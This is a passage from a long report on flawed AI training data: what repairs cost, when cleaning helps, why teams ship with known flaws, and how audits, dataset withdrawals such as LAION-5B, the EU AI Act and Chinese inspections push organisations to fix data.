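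The detailed annotations helped identify which repair to pay for. Three face-matching models were less accurate for people who use the pronoun "she", and Xiang and colleagues traced this to greater variety in their hairstyles. A developer could therefore make the models less sensitive to hair instead of collecting more women's faces.

Pretraining text costs almost nothing to copy from the web, but writing it took a lot of work. In *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, Kandpal and Raffel (2025) estimated what it would cost to pay people to write the training data of 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024. They assumed that a person types 30 words a minute without stopping to think and earns $3.85 an hour, the median of the minimum wages in 167 countries. At that rate, a trillion words would cost about $2.1 billion.

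On these assumptions, the text for every model would have cost at least ten times as much as the training run. It would have cost about 300 times as much for GPT-4 and about 6,000 times as much for DeepSeek-V3. For eight of ten companies that train large models, the text would cost more than 10% of annual revenue, and for three it would cost more than all of it.

The wage and speed make this a low estimate of the labour. At the same rate, the 40 million words of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* would have cost $85,560, but its 15th edition cost $32 million before printing. The figure is more open to dispute as an estimate of what developers ought to pay, because it is the cost of writing the text again. A developer needs only permission to use a copy, and many authors had already earned money from their readers or employers. The method also prices every word alike, so a content farm's output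 counts as much as a textbook. Kandpal and Raffel add that even a willing company would struggle to pay, because most web pages don't identify their authors in machine-readable form.

We can use the same arithmetic to estimate the cost of filling a gap in a text collection. Ten million new words in a small language such as Lingala would cost about $21,000 at Kandpal and Raffel's rate and $8 million at the *Britannica*'s. Ordinary, competent prose probably costs something in between. A developer who can't replace a whole corpus could still afford to commission text for the languages where filters leave almost nothing.

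### When cleaning does nothing or does harm

Cleaning by software costs little, which makes it the repair that teams are most likely to try first. Li, Rao and colleagues (2019), in *CleanML*, tested it on 14 tables of data with seven standard kinds of model. For each combination they split the data into training and test sets in 20 different ways, and used statistical tests to decide whether cleaning had helped, harmed or made no clear difference:

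| Fault | Helped | No clear difference | Harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing values | 49% | 27% | 24% |
| Wrong labels | 47% | 38% | 15% |
| Outliers | 31% | 61% | 8% |
| Inconsistent spellings | 12% | 88% | 0% |
| Duplicates | 11% | 67% | 22% |

For missing values, the comparison is between filling the gaps and deleting the incomplete rows.

The figure for wrong labels combines two very different results. Li, Rao and colleagues compared models trained on the original and cleaned labels, using the same cleaned test set, and found that cleaning raised accuracy in 19% of cases and lowered it in 22%. When they kept the model and cleaned the test labels, measured accuracy rose in 75% of cases. Some of that rise probably comes from the cleaning tool, confident learning, which bases its corrections on one model's predictions and so makes the labels easier for another model to match.

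The effect of cleaning depended most on the dataset. Filling in missing values helped in 86% of the experiments on one set of census data and in 6% of those on Airbnb listings. How reliably the software detected errors also mattered. The two programs that looked for duplicates often deleted records that were not duplicates, and the more aggressive one made results worse in 34% of cases, compared with 11% for the simpler one. Advanced methods for filling in missing values did no better than inserting an average or the most common value. The choice of model mattered less, except that models that compare each case with its neighbours gained more from removing outliers.

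Li, Rao and colleagues recommend trying several cleaning methods and keeping the one that scores best on a validation set. This eliminated the harmful cases for outliers, but for duplicates the chosen method still did harm in three of eight cases.

Careful cleaning by people usually did better than automatic cleaning where the researchers could compare the two. On one clothing dataset, which had real label errors rather than errors the researchers had added, automatic cleaning did harm in nine of 14 experiments, and labels corrected by hand gave better models than the best automatic method. Filling in missing values by hand also gave better models on the one dataset where people had looked up the right answers. For inconsistent spellings, hand-written rules made no difference. These are only a few datasets, but the advantage of correction by hand agrees with the document audit described earlier,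 in which seven people's corrections improved nearly every model and confident learning missed most of the errors.

The experiments used tables and mostly older kinds of model, so they are weak evidence about photographs or language models. Later work on tables found similar results. Sabella (2026), in *Learning from Quality, Not for It*, added errors to 15 datasets, either at random or in a way that depended on the values themselves. When the errors depended on the values, one cleaning procedure left the model doing worse than it did with no cleaning.

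Filling gaps in data can remove useful information when the gap itself is a warning sign. In intensive care, for example, a missing temperature may be a sign that a patient is very sick, and software that fills in the ward's average would then make that patient look normal.

Sabella proposes leaving the errors in place and telling the model which columns are unreliable, so that it adjusts less to them during training. Across the tests, this ranked above both cleaning procedures and used a tenth or less of their computing time. But the model was told exactly where the errors were, because Sabella had put them there. A hospital would have to locate the errors itself, and the comparison leaves out the cost of paying someone to do so.

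## Why teams go ahead with data they know is flawed

The hospital group could finish its audit, price the repairs and still release a model trained on photographs that include no older patients with darker skin. Most of what researchers know about such decisions comes from interviews with the people who make them. *Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do* (Wang and Groth, 2026) quotes a model builder at a bank discussing models that do well on average but badly for particular groups: "We want to fix it, but the business still wants the model live." Closing these gaps usually takes new data or redesigned features, which are hard to justify when a delivery date is close.

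Some teams in these studies knew what was wrong with their data, some only suspected a problem, and others learned of it years after release.

### Data cascades

Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues interviewed 53 people between May and July 2020 for *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (2021). All of them applied AI in areas where mistakes can hurt people or wildlife, such as cancer detection, lending or landslide warning. Twenty-three worked in or on projects in India, 16 in the US and 14 in East and West Africa, mostly Nigeria.

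The study introduced the term "data cascade" for a series of compounding events in which a data problem causes harm at later stages and creates technical debt, the extra work a team has to do later because it took a shortcut earlier. In one example, models trained on clean images to detect eye disease missed the disease in use when the images had small specks of dust on them.

Of the interviewees, 49 (92%) had experienced at least one cascade, and 24 (45.3%) had experienced two or more in a given project. The researchers coded each transcript for the cascades that the person described, so 92% is the share of interviewees who described one, not an estimate of how many AI projects go wrong. The interviewees had typically worked in AI for more than four years, long enough to have seen several projects, and the researchers found many of them through professional networks and personal contacts.

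The paper sorts the cascades by what set them off and gives percentages for each region, which convert to these numbers of people:

| Trigger | All (53) | India (23) | East and West Africa (14) | US (16) | How teams noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messy conditions in the physical world | 29 | 13 | 6 | 10 | Poor performance after release |
| Too little expertise in the field of use | 23 | 11 | 8 | 4 | Poor performance, or experts consulted afterwards |
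| Conflicting rewards | 17 | 7 | 8 | 2 | Poor performance, or soured relations with partners |
| Poor documentation between organisations | 11 | 4 | 5 | 2 | Manual review, mostly by chance |

One person in the African group counts for seven percentage points, so the regional differences are only suggestive.

Cascades caused by physical conditions took the longest to appear, up to two or three years, and almost always appeared after release. In an Indian road-safety project, slight camera movements in bad weather could stop the system from detecting traffic violations.

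In one case, a lack of expertise led to downstream problems with a model that predicted where poachers would strike. Patrollers told the developers that the predicted locations were wrong, and most poaching attacks turned out to be missing from the data. The patrols were already short of resources, so wrong predictions could have concentrated them in one area and left others unprotected. An interviewee who worked on credit and insurance in India thought that 10% to 15% of past claims decisions were wrong. The team knew its labels contained these errors but had no way to correct them.

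Data collectors' incentives conflict with a project's needs when they gain nothing from collecting good data. A community health worker in India said the pay was 3,000 rupees a month whether or not the data were good. In another Indian project, 25% to 30% of doctors' recordings were too short to use until the developers explained why length mattered.

One American team lost four months of medical robotics data because of poor documentation, after partners changed the data's format without understanding what it was for. Another team took detailed notes on an ocean expedition. The recorded time of a lunch break later helped to explain a fault and save a large part of the dataset.

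Most teams had no direct measure of their data's quality. They relied on the accuracy of the whole system, which they could measure only late and which can be high even when the model fits only a narrow range of real conditions. Sambasivan and colleagues attribute this partly to education and career incentives. University courses used clean, ready-made datasets, but 74% of the interviewees had to collect data from scratch. Publications about models led to jobs, while improvements to data were hard to track or reward. Some clients expected "magic", and some teams responded by tuning a model to look good in a demonstration.

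The teams with the fewest cascades checked their work at every step, ran models often, kept clear records, monitored incoming data and worked closely with experts and partners in the field. Some interviewees thought it would have helped to tell those partners more about the project. One reported that partners became more careful when given live indicators of data quality. In *Data Cascades in Machine Learning*, a summary for a wider audience, Sambasivan (2021) also asks employers to reward people for collecting, labelling, cleaning and maintaining data.

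### Why product teams hesitate

For *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems*, Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) interviewed 35 people from 25 teams at ten large companies about commercial products such as search engines, chatbots and image captioning. They then surveyed 267 practitioners. Among the fifth of respondents whose teams had tried to fix unfair behaviour, 73% had collected more training data, the most common remedy.

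Teams seldom knew how much data would be enough. A product manager described the method as "hope and trial and error", and a developer on the same team said the first guess was often wrong and each attempt could take two weeks. Teams also worried about side effects, because a repair that improved the measurements could still change the product in ways some users disliked. A team that delays a launch therefore loses time without knowing whether the product will improve.

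Many teams also avoided the choice by not measuring fairness. Of the respondents whose teams had found no fairness problems, 80% suspected they had missed some. Only 23% said their team had fairness measures to track, though only about 70 people were asked. Over a third of all respondents said their team didn't prioritise fairness at all.

These figures may make the industry look better than it is. Holstein and colleagues deliberately approached teams whose products had been in the news for bias and recruited others by referral, so their interviewees were probably more motivated than most practitioners. Many worked on fairness in their own time.

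Teams can sometimes fix a harm without fixing the data. One captioning program often labelled pictures of female doctors "nurse", and its developers traced the error to imbalances in the training data. They solved the problem by having the program write "healthcare professional" for both doctors and nurses. Other quick fixes, such as blocking certain outputs, sometimes caused new unfairness.

### What dataset makers say about their compromises

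Makers of public datasets have deadlines and budgets even though they have no product to launch. For *The social construction of datasets* (2024), Orr and Crawford interviewed 18 of them in 2022, mostly at universities and non-profit organisations. A creator of IKEA Assembly, a set of recordings of people assembling furniture, had wanted a balance of men and women but ended up with too many men. Time and money were short and, the creator said, "we didn't want to throw out data that we'd already collected".

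The interviews also explain why the C4 team used a word list that removed so much African American English. One of C4's creators said the team adopted the list unchanged because editing it would have meant imposing their own beliefs about what is obscene. They didn't expect the filter to hurt the model, since the standard tests rarely mention sex. In hindsight, the same person called the filter "very poor and boneheaded". None of the nine people on the project had taken charge of the dataset.

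Another creator said that academic reviewers copy a paper's stated limitations into their reasons for rejecting it. That would punish the most candid authors and make it harder to follow *Building Better Datasets* (2024), in which dataset creators recommend communicating a dataset's limits clearly. *Do Datasets Have Politics?* (2021), an analysis of papers that introduce image datasets, concluded that their authors value efficiency over care and work on models over work on data.

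Documentation has the same problem, because the person who does the work of writing it isn't the one who benefits. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) cites a study of 45 practitioners in 28 organisations who ranked documentation among their biggest difficulties. They found the documentation of public datasets "never sufficient for model teams to understand the data". *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) checked the records of 100 popular datasets and found that instructions for use were the most complete part, while information about how the data were produced and who would maintain them was very poor. Publishers have more reason to write instructions, which attract users, than a full history, which mostly helps people looking for faults.

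Better templates alone may not change this. Organisations had proposed many documentation formats, but it was still unclear how to fit them into daily work, so Chang and Custis (2022) interviewed 24 practitioners for *Understanding Implementation Challenges in Machine Learning Documentation*. Wang and Groth found that teams still usually wrote their records afterwards, and that the records soon went out of date. One interviewee in finance spent weeks each year on a 200-page compliance report.

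### What has changed since the older studies

The 2018 and 2021 studies describe an industry that mostly trained its own models and labelled data by hand. For *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems*, Gopinath, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners from nine organisations between April and June 2026, more than half of them in the car industry. They found data problems spreading even in mature organisations that took data seriously. Each team could vouch for its own source, model or check, but nobody was responsible for the whole chain, so a defect could pass through several stages that each looked correct.

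Teams can now find faults in their data earlier. An engineer who couldn't check every lane marking in the training data used a first model to find suspicious ones. When the model's error on a sequence was unusually high, the team assumed the annotation was wrong and had it redone. But the model misses what its training annotations miss, as in the audit of the scanned tobacco documents. AI agents have also made some searches very cheap, as in the Slovak web corpus. Finding faults is easier than it was in 2020, but collecting photographs from villages costs about as much as before.

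Teams cannot always fix a known flaw by spending more money. Gopinath and colleagues describe a fleet-data team that had records of 10,000 car crashes. Severe impacts destroy the recording equipment, so the team lacked the most important 10% of crashes, which it estimated accounted for 95% of fatal accidents. To cover those crashes, it would need another source, such as police or hospital records.

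People still seem to complain that nobody rewards data work. Wang and Groth interviewed 14 people in the European Union between April and December 2025, and many still called such work invisible and short of resources. *Machine Learning Practitioners' Views on Data Quality* (2026), a European survey, found that practitioners maintain data quality mainly for the sake of performance. It also found that bias is harder to fix than faults such as missing values, because bias depends on earlier choices about collection and on who is responsible for what.

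The newer studies cover different questions from Holstein and colleagues' study, so they can't show whether more teams now prioritise fairness. One covers only the EU and the other mostly the car industry, so they also can't update Sambasivan and colleagues' findings on health workers in India or field partners in Africa.

### When going ahead is rational

Going ahead with flawed data can be sensible for a team even when it is bad for everyone else. The cost of repairing the data is immediate and certain, but the benefit is uncertain, and the harm from leaving it flawed comes later and falls mostly on other people.

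Suppose the hospital group's developers can fill the gap in their photographs for $60,000. The repair would prevent $200,000 of expected harm, mainly to patients whose cancers the model would otherwise miss. The developers would bear only a tenth of that harm, $20,000, through complaints and rework, so they go ahead without the repair, even though its total benefit would exceed its cost by $140,000. The repair would be worth the cost to them only if they bore at least 30% of the harm.

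The table varies one assumption at a time:

| Situation | Team pays | Team saves | Team's choice | Net gain to everyone from repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | $60,000 | $20,000 | Go ahead | $140,000 |
| Repair has a 50% chance of working | $60,000 | $10,000 | Go ahead | $40,000 |
| Repair has a 25% chance of working | $60,000 | $5,000 | Go ahead | −$10,000 |
| Repair delays the launch, which costs patients $150,000 in lost benefit | $60,000 | $20,000 | Go ahead | −$10,000 |
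| Employer pays $45,000 of the cost | $15,000 | $20,000 | Repair | $140,000 |
| Team plans for the gap before collecting, at a cost of $15,000 | $15,000 | $20,000 | Repair | $185,000 |

The team makes the same choice in the first four rows, but the choice is wrong for everyone in two of them and right in the other two. An outsider who knows only that a team used flawed data can't tell whether it was the right choice without an estimate of what the repair would achieve. A learning curve can sometimes provide that estimate.

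The last row is the most encouraging because the team fixes the data out of self-interest. A clinic that photographs a wider range of patients from the start doesn't have to collect the missing photographs later.

A cheap precaution can also make repairing the data no longer worth its cost. Suppose that for $5,000 the hospital group could tell family doctors to send every older patient with darker skin to a specialist, whatever the model's answer, and that this would prevent $150,000 of the harm. The developers would do it because it would reduce their own losses by $15,000. The remaining $50,000 of harm would not justify a $60,000 repair. The rule would add the cost of extra appointments, and it works only if the developers know about the gap and doctors follow the rule.

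The main objection to this account is that teams often bear much more than a tenth of the harm. Many of the cascades that Sambasivan and colleagues recorded harmed the developers themselves, who threw away datasets, repeated months of work or abandoned projects. Going ahead was probably against those teams' own interests, and better information might have been enough to prevent it. But cascades that take two or three years to appear may harm whoever has the job by then. If the developers see only a 50% chance that they will still be responsible, they would have to bear 60% of the harm instead of 30% before the repair seemed worthwhile to them. Outside pressure, such as fines or public audits, can raise their share.

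The arithmetic also leaves out practitioners' concern for other people. Sambasivan and colleagues describe their interviewees as deeply committed to the people their systems affected, and one of Wang and Groth's interviewees took more care with personal data after thinking about it as a customer. Such people give some weight to others' losses, but deadlines and budgets still limit what they can do.

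### Which conditions go with repair

Four conditions inside organisations recur in these studies: authority to delay a launch, contact with experts in the field, credit for data work, and early measurement broken down by group. The evidence for them varies in strength, and none of it is experimental.

The evidence on authority to delay is mostly what people say they would do. Wang and Groth asked interviewees to imagine a promising dataset of unclear origin. Several said they would block it, even under pressure from management, until somebody had clarified its legal basis. Others admitted that people sometimes give in to the pressure, and one would have run experiments with the data just to see whether it helped. A veto would also do little if it belonged to a manager whose bonus depends on the launch date.

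Contact with experts has the best support. Some cases show how it helps, as when the patrollers pointed out what the poaching data lacked, and the teams with the fewest cascades had close contact with experts. But those teams may also have had more money and time, which would reduce cascades in other ways. Sambasivan and colleagues say that avoiding cascades depended partly on resources, including whether the region had any experts to ask.

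The argument for giving people credit for data work rests largely on complaints that they don't get it. None of these studies followed an organisation that began to reward data work and then repaired more of its data. Rewards can also make data worse. In a few projects, field workers paid by the task made up data, and high payments sometimes led to too many samples of one kind.

Early measurement by group helps teams discover problems. The captioning team credited a carefully built test set with exposing the error about female doctors, and other interviewees said that figures would help them persuade colleagues that a problem was real. But measurement alone isn't enough to get problems fixed, since the modeller at the bank already knew about the gaps.

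Even a large survey can mislead on this point. If teams that test for bias report more bias problems, the most likely reason is that they test because they have the problems, as *Machine Learning Practitioners' Views on Data Quality* warns about its own correlations. A company with many projects could learn more by giving a random half of its teams an early report of error by group, giving the other half the usual average error, and counting how many of the faults each half fixed before launch.

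## What makes organisations repair or withdraw a dataset

People outside an organisation can press it to repair or withdraw flawed data. Auditors can publish named companies' error rates, researchers can reveal something in a dataset that its makers can't defend, and governments can set legal duties and send inspectors. The evidence is strongest for public audits, because researchers measured the same products before and after one.

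### Naming companies in a public audit

In 2018 the Gender Shades audit reported that commercial face-analysis programs misjudged the sex of darker-skinned women far more often than that of lighter-skinned men. Raji and Buolamwini's *Actionable Auditing* (2019) checked what the companies had done about it.

Buolamwini and Gebru had shared the original results with the companies before the public, much as security researchers report a software flaw. On 19 December 2017 they sent the paper, without the company names, to Microsoft, IBM and Face++. The New York Times published the results with the names on 9 February 2018. On 21 August 2018, Raji and Buolamwini ran the same portraits of members of parliament through the three companies' latest programs. They also tested programs from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had left out. No company had received the portraits in the meantime,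 so none could have trained on them.

| Company | Named in first audit | Overall error, 2017 | Overall error, 2018 | Darker women, 2017 | Darker women, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.3% | 0.5% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 10.0% | 1.6% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | No | not tested | 8.7% | not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | not tested | 6.6% | not tested | 22.5% |

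IBM released a new version 66 days after the private notice, Microsoft after 189 days and Face++ after 190. Microsoft said it had expanded its training data and begun collecting more faces with attention to skin tone, gender and age, so its improvement came at least partly from repairing data. Amazon and Kairos, which had not been named, had error rates in August 2018 much like those of the named companies 15 months earlier. This is the main evidence that companies improved more slowly when they were not named.

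The comparison is still much weaker than a controlled trial. Nobody tested Amazon or Kairos on these portraits in 2017, so either may have improved a good deal from a worse start. The choice of companies wasn't random either, since Raji and Buolamwini picked Amazon because police were using its face recognition and Kairos because it had commented publicly on the first audit. Kairos therefore knew about the problem and still had a high error rate six months after that audit was published. Perhaps it felt less pressure because the auditors had not named it, or perhaps it needed more time, but five companies are too few to tell.

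The improvement may also be narrower than it looks in the table. The companies knew the auditors had used posed official portraits, and a program that handles those well may still fail on a dim phone picture. Raji and Buolamwini also left out any face that a program failed to detect, so failing to detect darker faces would not have lowered a program's score.

They think it mattered that the audit named several competitors at once, because a company that did nothing would look bad beside a rival that had fixed its product. If so, an audit that covers only one company or hides the names would achieve less.

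Later changes mostly concerned who could use the technology. In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM stopped selling general-purpose face recognition, and Amazon and Microsoft stopped selling theirs to American police. In 2022 Microsoft began withdrawing the features that estimated a person's gender and age. The audits were one of several pressures behind these decisions. Some programs still have similar gaps in accuracy. In 2025 the UK's National Physical Laboratory measured one in a program British police were using.

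### The withdrawal of LAION-5B

LAION, a small German non-profit that relies heavily on volunteers, released LAION-5B in March 2022. The dataset listed 5.85 billion web addresses of images, each with a caption. Developers trained image generators, including early versions of Stable Diffusion, on parts of it. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that 3,226 entries appeared to lead to images of child sexual abuse. Outside organisations had confirmed 1,008 of them. LAION took the dataset offline as the findings came out.

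Thiel could not view the images to check them, because possessing such material is a crime in most countries. He began with entries that LAION's software had scored as probably unsafe. He then submitted their addresses to PhotoDNA, a service that compares an image's fingerprint with those of known abuse images, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection helped confirm the matches.

LAION could have arranged such a check before release, but had no obligation to. It could not have done the check alone, because child-protection organisations share their fingerprints only with groups they trust. Checking a random sample would not have helped, because only about one in 1.8 million entries was suspect.

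LAION had been warned, though. In 2021 Abeba Birhane, Vinay Prabhu and Emmanuel Kahembwe found pornography and images of rape in LAION-400M, the dataset's smaller predecessor. When LAION published the larger dataset, it added scores to flag images that were probably sexual and advised against using the data in finished products, but it left the checking to whoever downloaded the list.

In August 2024 LAION released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B. LAION had checked its links against addresses and fingerprints from the Internet Watch Foundation, the Canadian centre and Stanford, and removed 2,236 of them. If it had removed only those, anyone with an old copy could have found the illegal links by comparing the two versions. LAION therefore also removed tens of millions of harmless links, so people can clean their old copies without learning which links were illegal.

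The repair covers only images that somebody had already identified, and it does nothing about models that developers trained on the old version. Withdrawing a dataset has the same limit. In 2020 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology withdrew 80 Million Tiny Images after Prabhu and Birhane found slurs among its labels. Its makers decided against a repair because the images were too small and too numerous for people to check reliably. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two of the test sets in which researchers later counted label errors, are subsets of that collection and remain in everyday use.

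### What Article 10 of the AI Act requires

Both datasets were public, and both withdrawals were voluntary. The European Union's AI Act makes data quality a legal duty for high-risk systems, such as those for recruitment, credit decisions and many medical devices. The European Commission's first draft, in 2021, would have required training data to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete", a standard no large dataset could meet. Article 10 of the final law, from 2024, requires data that are "sufficiently representative" and "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete" in view of the system's intended purpose.

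The other duties in Article 10 resemble an audit. Developers must be able to account for:

- where the data came from and how people labelled and cleaned them
- what they assume the data measure
- possible biases that could affect health, safety or fundamental rights, and what they have done about them
- gaps in the data, and how to deal with them

The data must also suit the place and setting where the system will be used, as far as the intended purpose requires. The hospital group would therefore have to explain why photographs from three city clinics are enough for village surgeries. If it had used past referrals as labels, it would have to state its assumption that referral reflects need.

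The qualifying words make the law possible to obey, but "sufficiently representative" does not settle whether, for example, 30 photographs of older patients with darker skin are enough. European standards bodies are drafting two documents that should narrow the question, prEN 18283 on bias and prEN 18284 on the quality and governance of data. In July 2026 Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) reported that both drafts had gone to the Commission, with public consultation expected in September. A vote and publication follow the consultation, and the Commission then has to adopt the standards officially before companies can use them as evidence that they comply.

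The EU postponed the duties partly because progress on standards was slow. An amendment that took effect in July moved the start date to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment software, and to 2 August 2028 for systems under existing product-safety laws, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The hospital group's tool would probably count as a medical device and fall under the later date.

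It is too early to say whether Article 10 leads anyone to repair a dataset. The transition rules may even discourage repairs for a while. Orrick notes that systems already on the market on 2 December 2027 have to comply only if their makers substantially modify them afterwards. This gives a company with doubtful data a reason to launch before the deadline. If regulators treat retraining on better data as a substantial modification, the company will also have a reason to leave the data alone after launch. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 regardless.

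Once the duties apply, fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small firms. The hospital group's developers in the earlier example would pay $60,000 for a repair that saved them $20,000, so an expected fine of more than $40,000 would change their decision. If regulators caught one such fault in a hundred, the fine would have to exceed $4 million, which is well below the maximum. The chance of getting caught matters as much as the size of the fine, and nobody knows yet how often regulators will look at training data.

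### Checking for bias with protected information

To compare error rates between groups, an auditor has to know who belongs to which group. European data-protection law forbids organisations to process information about health, religion, sexual orientation and racial or ethnic origin unless an exception applies. This rule doesn't cover age or sex. A company could therefore check its model for a gap between men and women fairly easily, but it risked breaking the law if it recorded ethnicity to check for a gap between ethnic groups.

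Leaving information such as race out of the data doesn't make a model fair. The health-spending algorithm didn't use race but still ranked Black patients too low, and Obermeyer and colleagues could measure the harm only because the hospital had recorded patients' race.

Collecting the information has its own risks. A file of patients' ethnic origins can leak, or a later owner can use it to discriminate. Patients may also have good reasons to refuse to give the information. In January 2019, after the Gender Shades audit, IBM released Diversity in Faces, a set of about a million photographs with measurements of facial features, to help researchers make face recognition fairer. IBM had taken the pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr without asking the people in them, and some of those people sued.

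The 2024 law already allowed developers of high-risk systems to process protected information when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The July amendment extends this permission to other AI systems and models. According to Orrick, a team must first consider whether synthetic or less sensitive data would do. If not, it has to disguise identities, restrict access and sharing, and delete the information in good time. The permission comes with no new duty to look for bias, so teams working outside the high-risk category can still choose not to check.

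"Strictly necessary" is hard to apply when a group is rare. Suppose the hospital group wants to measure the model's error on darker skin with a standard error of two percentage points. If the error is about 20%, it needs 400 patients with darker skin. They make up 4% of its target patients, so it would have to ask a random sample of 10,000 people about their skin tone or ethnicity to find them. It could keep the answers of those 400 and of 400 others for comparison, and delete the other 9,200. Recording 10,000 people's answers to use 800 looks excessive, but a smaller sample might miss the gap in error between the two groups.

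The group could instead recruit 800 volunteers to have their skin photographed and graded. Unlike the people in IBM's collection, they would have agreed to this use of their pictures, though they may differ from ordinary patients. At the $74 an image that Sony AI paid for its FHIBE collection, the photographs would cost about $59,000, not including diagnoses.

### Police inspections in China

Chinese authorities have begun to inspect AI firms. On 6 December 2026 the cybersecurity bureau of China's Ministry of Public Security published the results of a year of inspections of registered AI models and services. It found problems with the sourcing, labelling or use of training data at more than 60% of the companies (Faisal, 2026, *China's Police Found Training-Data Problems at Over 60% of the AI Firms*, which credits Bloomberg with first reporting the findings in English). One leading developer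 had left the vetting and training of its outsourced labellers entirely to suppliers and had not supervised the work.

The bureau did not name any of the companies, announce any penalties or say how many companies it had inspected, so the 60% could mean 13 firms out of 20 or 700 out of 1,100. Inspectors may also have gone first to the firms they suspected. The category is broad enough to cover both a firm that lost its suppliers' paperwork and a firm that trained on stolen records. The figure therefore shows little more than that such problems are not rare among the inspected firms.

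The bureau's advice gives a better idea of what inspectors look for. According to *公安部网安局：生成式人工智能安全，需要我们共同维护* (2026), a summary of the notice in the Chinese business daily 每日经济新闻, the bureau thinks most operators concentrate on stopping models from saying the wrong thing and can't show that they control how data move and what the data are used for. It wants companies to grade their outside data sources by risk and keep logs that let inspectors trace each source and its use. It also warns that if a company can't prove it has followed its own written rules, inspectors may treat those rules as evidence of poor management.

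This check differs from the sampling limits in China's national standard, which concern the content of the data. A corpus could pass the sampling test even if nobody can say where it came from. CSET's *National Standard of the People's Republic of China* is an English translation of the standard from a research centre at Georgetown University. In an opening note, the translators question how enforceable the stricter measures are when Chinese companies compete so fiercely and update models so quickly. The inspections suggest that their doubt was reasonable.

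China's internet regulator has also forced datasets offline. 新华网's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026), a July announcement on the state news agency's website, lists nine open-source datasets among the items that the regulator and its local offices removed in the first phase of a campaign that began in April. The announcement doesn't identify the datasets or explain what was wrong with them, so a developer who had trained on one could not learn from it that there was anything to fix. The regulator also credits the AI company DeepSeek with adding software that detects anomalies while it collects and prepares data, the only repair to a named company's data process in either announcement.

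Raji and Buolamwini think their audit worked because customers and competitors put pressure on the firms it named. The police bureau named nobody, so customers and competitors can't put pressure on the firms it criticised. But the police have the legal power to inspect firms again, which academic auditors lack. A second round of inspections at the same firms, with the number of firms published, would show whether the first one changed anything.

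### The dispute over disclosure

Disclosure laws rely on outsiders to press companies to repair or withdraw datasets. Orr (2026), who criticises these laws in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, explains that they are meant to let copyright holders, privacy advocates and researchers check whether companies have respected their interests, and to help customers choose between AI systems. A California law in force since January 2026 requires developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data in twelve categories, including its sources, any personal or copyrighted material, and how they cleaned it. The AI Act also requires a summary.

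So far the summaries have contained little that anyone could act on. OpenAI's summary lists public internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, and data from users and human labellers, but an author can't tell from it whether a particular book is included. Orr points out that copyright lawsuits give companies a reason to be vague, since a precise answer could help the other side. Elon Musk's xAI challenged the California law as a forced disclosure of trade secrets. It lost in federal court in March and is appealing.

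Orr argues that more detailed summaries of the same kind would not solve the problem, because a list of contents doesn't explain why anyone chose them. For example, companies keep secret how their web crawlers prioritise pages, and those priorities can favour older, well-linked sites in English. Documentation written afterwards also tends to present improvised choices as a tidy account, which hides the points at which someone could have objected. C4's published description mentioned the list of banned words, but Orr needed an interview to find out why the team had left the list unchanged.

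But a duty to publish reasons would have its own weakness, because companies could write the reasons afterwards with a lawyer's help, and the reasons would be as tidy as the documentation that Orr criticises. Inspectors who can demand records made at the time are harder to satisfy.

Orr's argument also doesn't apply to every fault. Thiel did not need to know LAION's reasons to find the abuse images, but he did need the full list of addresses, because no high-level summary would have revealed 3,226 links among 5.85 billion. Outsiders could search LAION-5B only because LAION had published all of it, and LAION lost its dataset for eight months as a result. Developers who keep their data private, or publish only a summary, have never faced an outside search like Thiel's.
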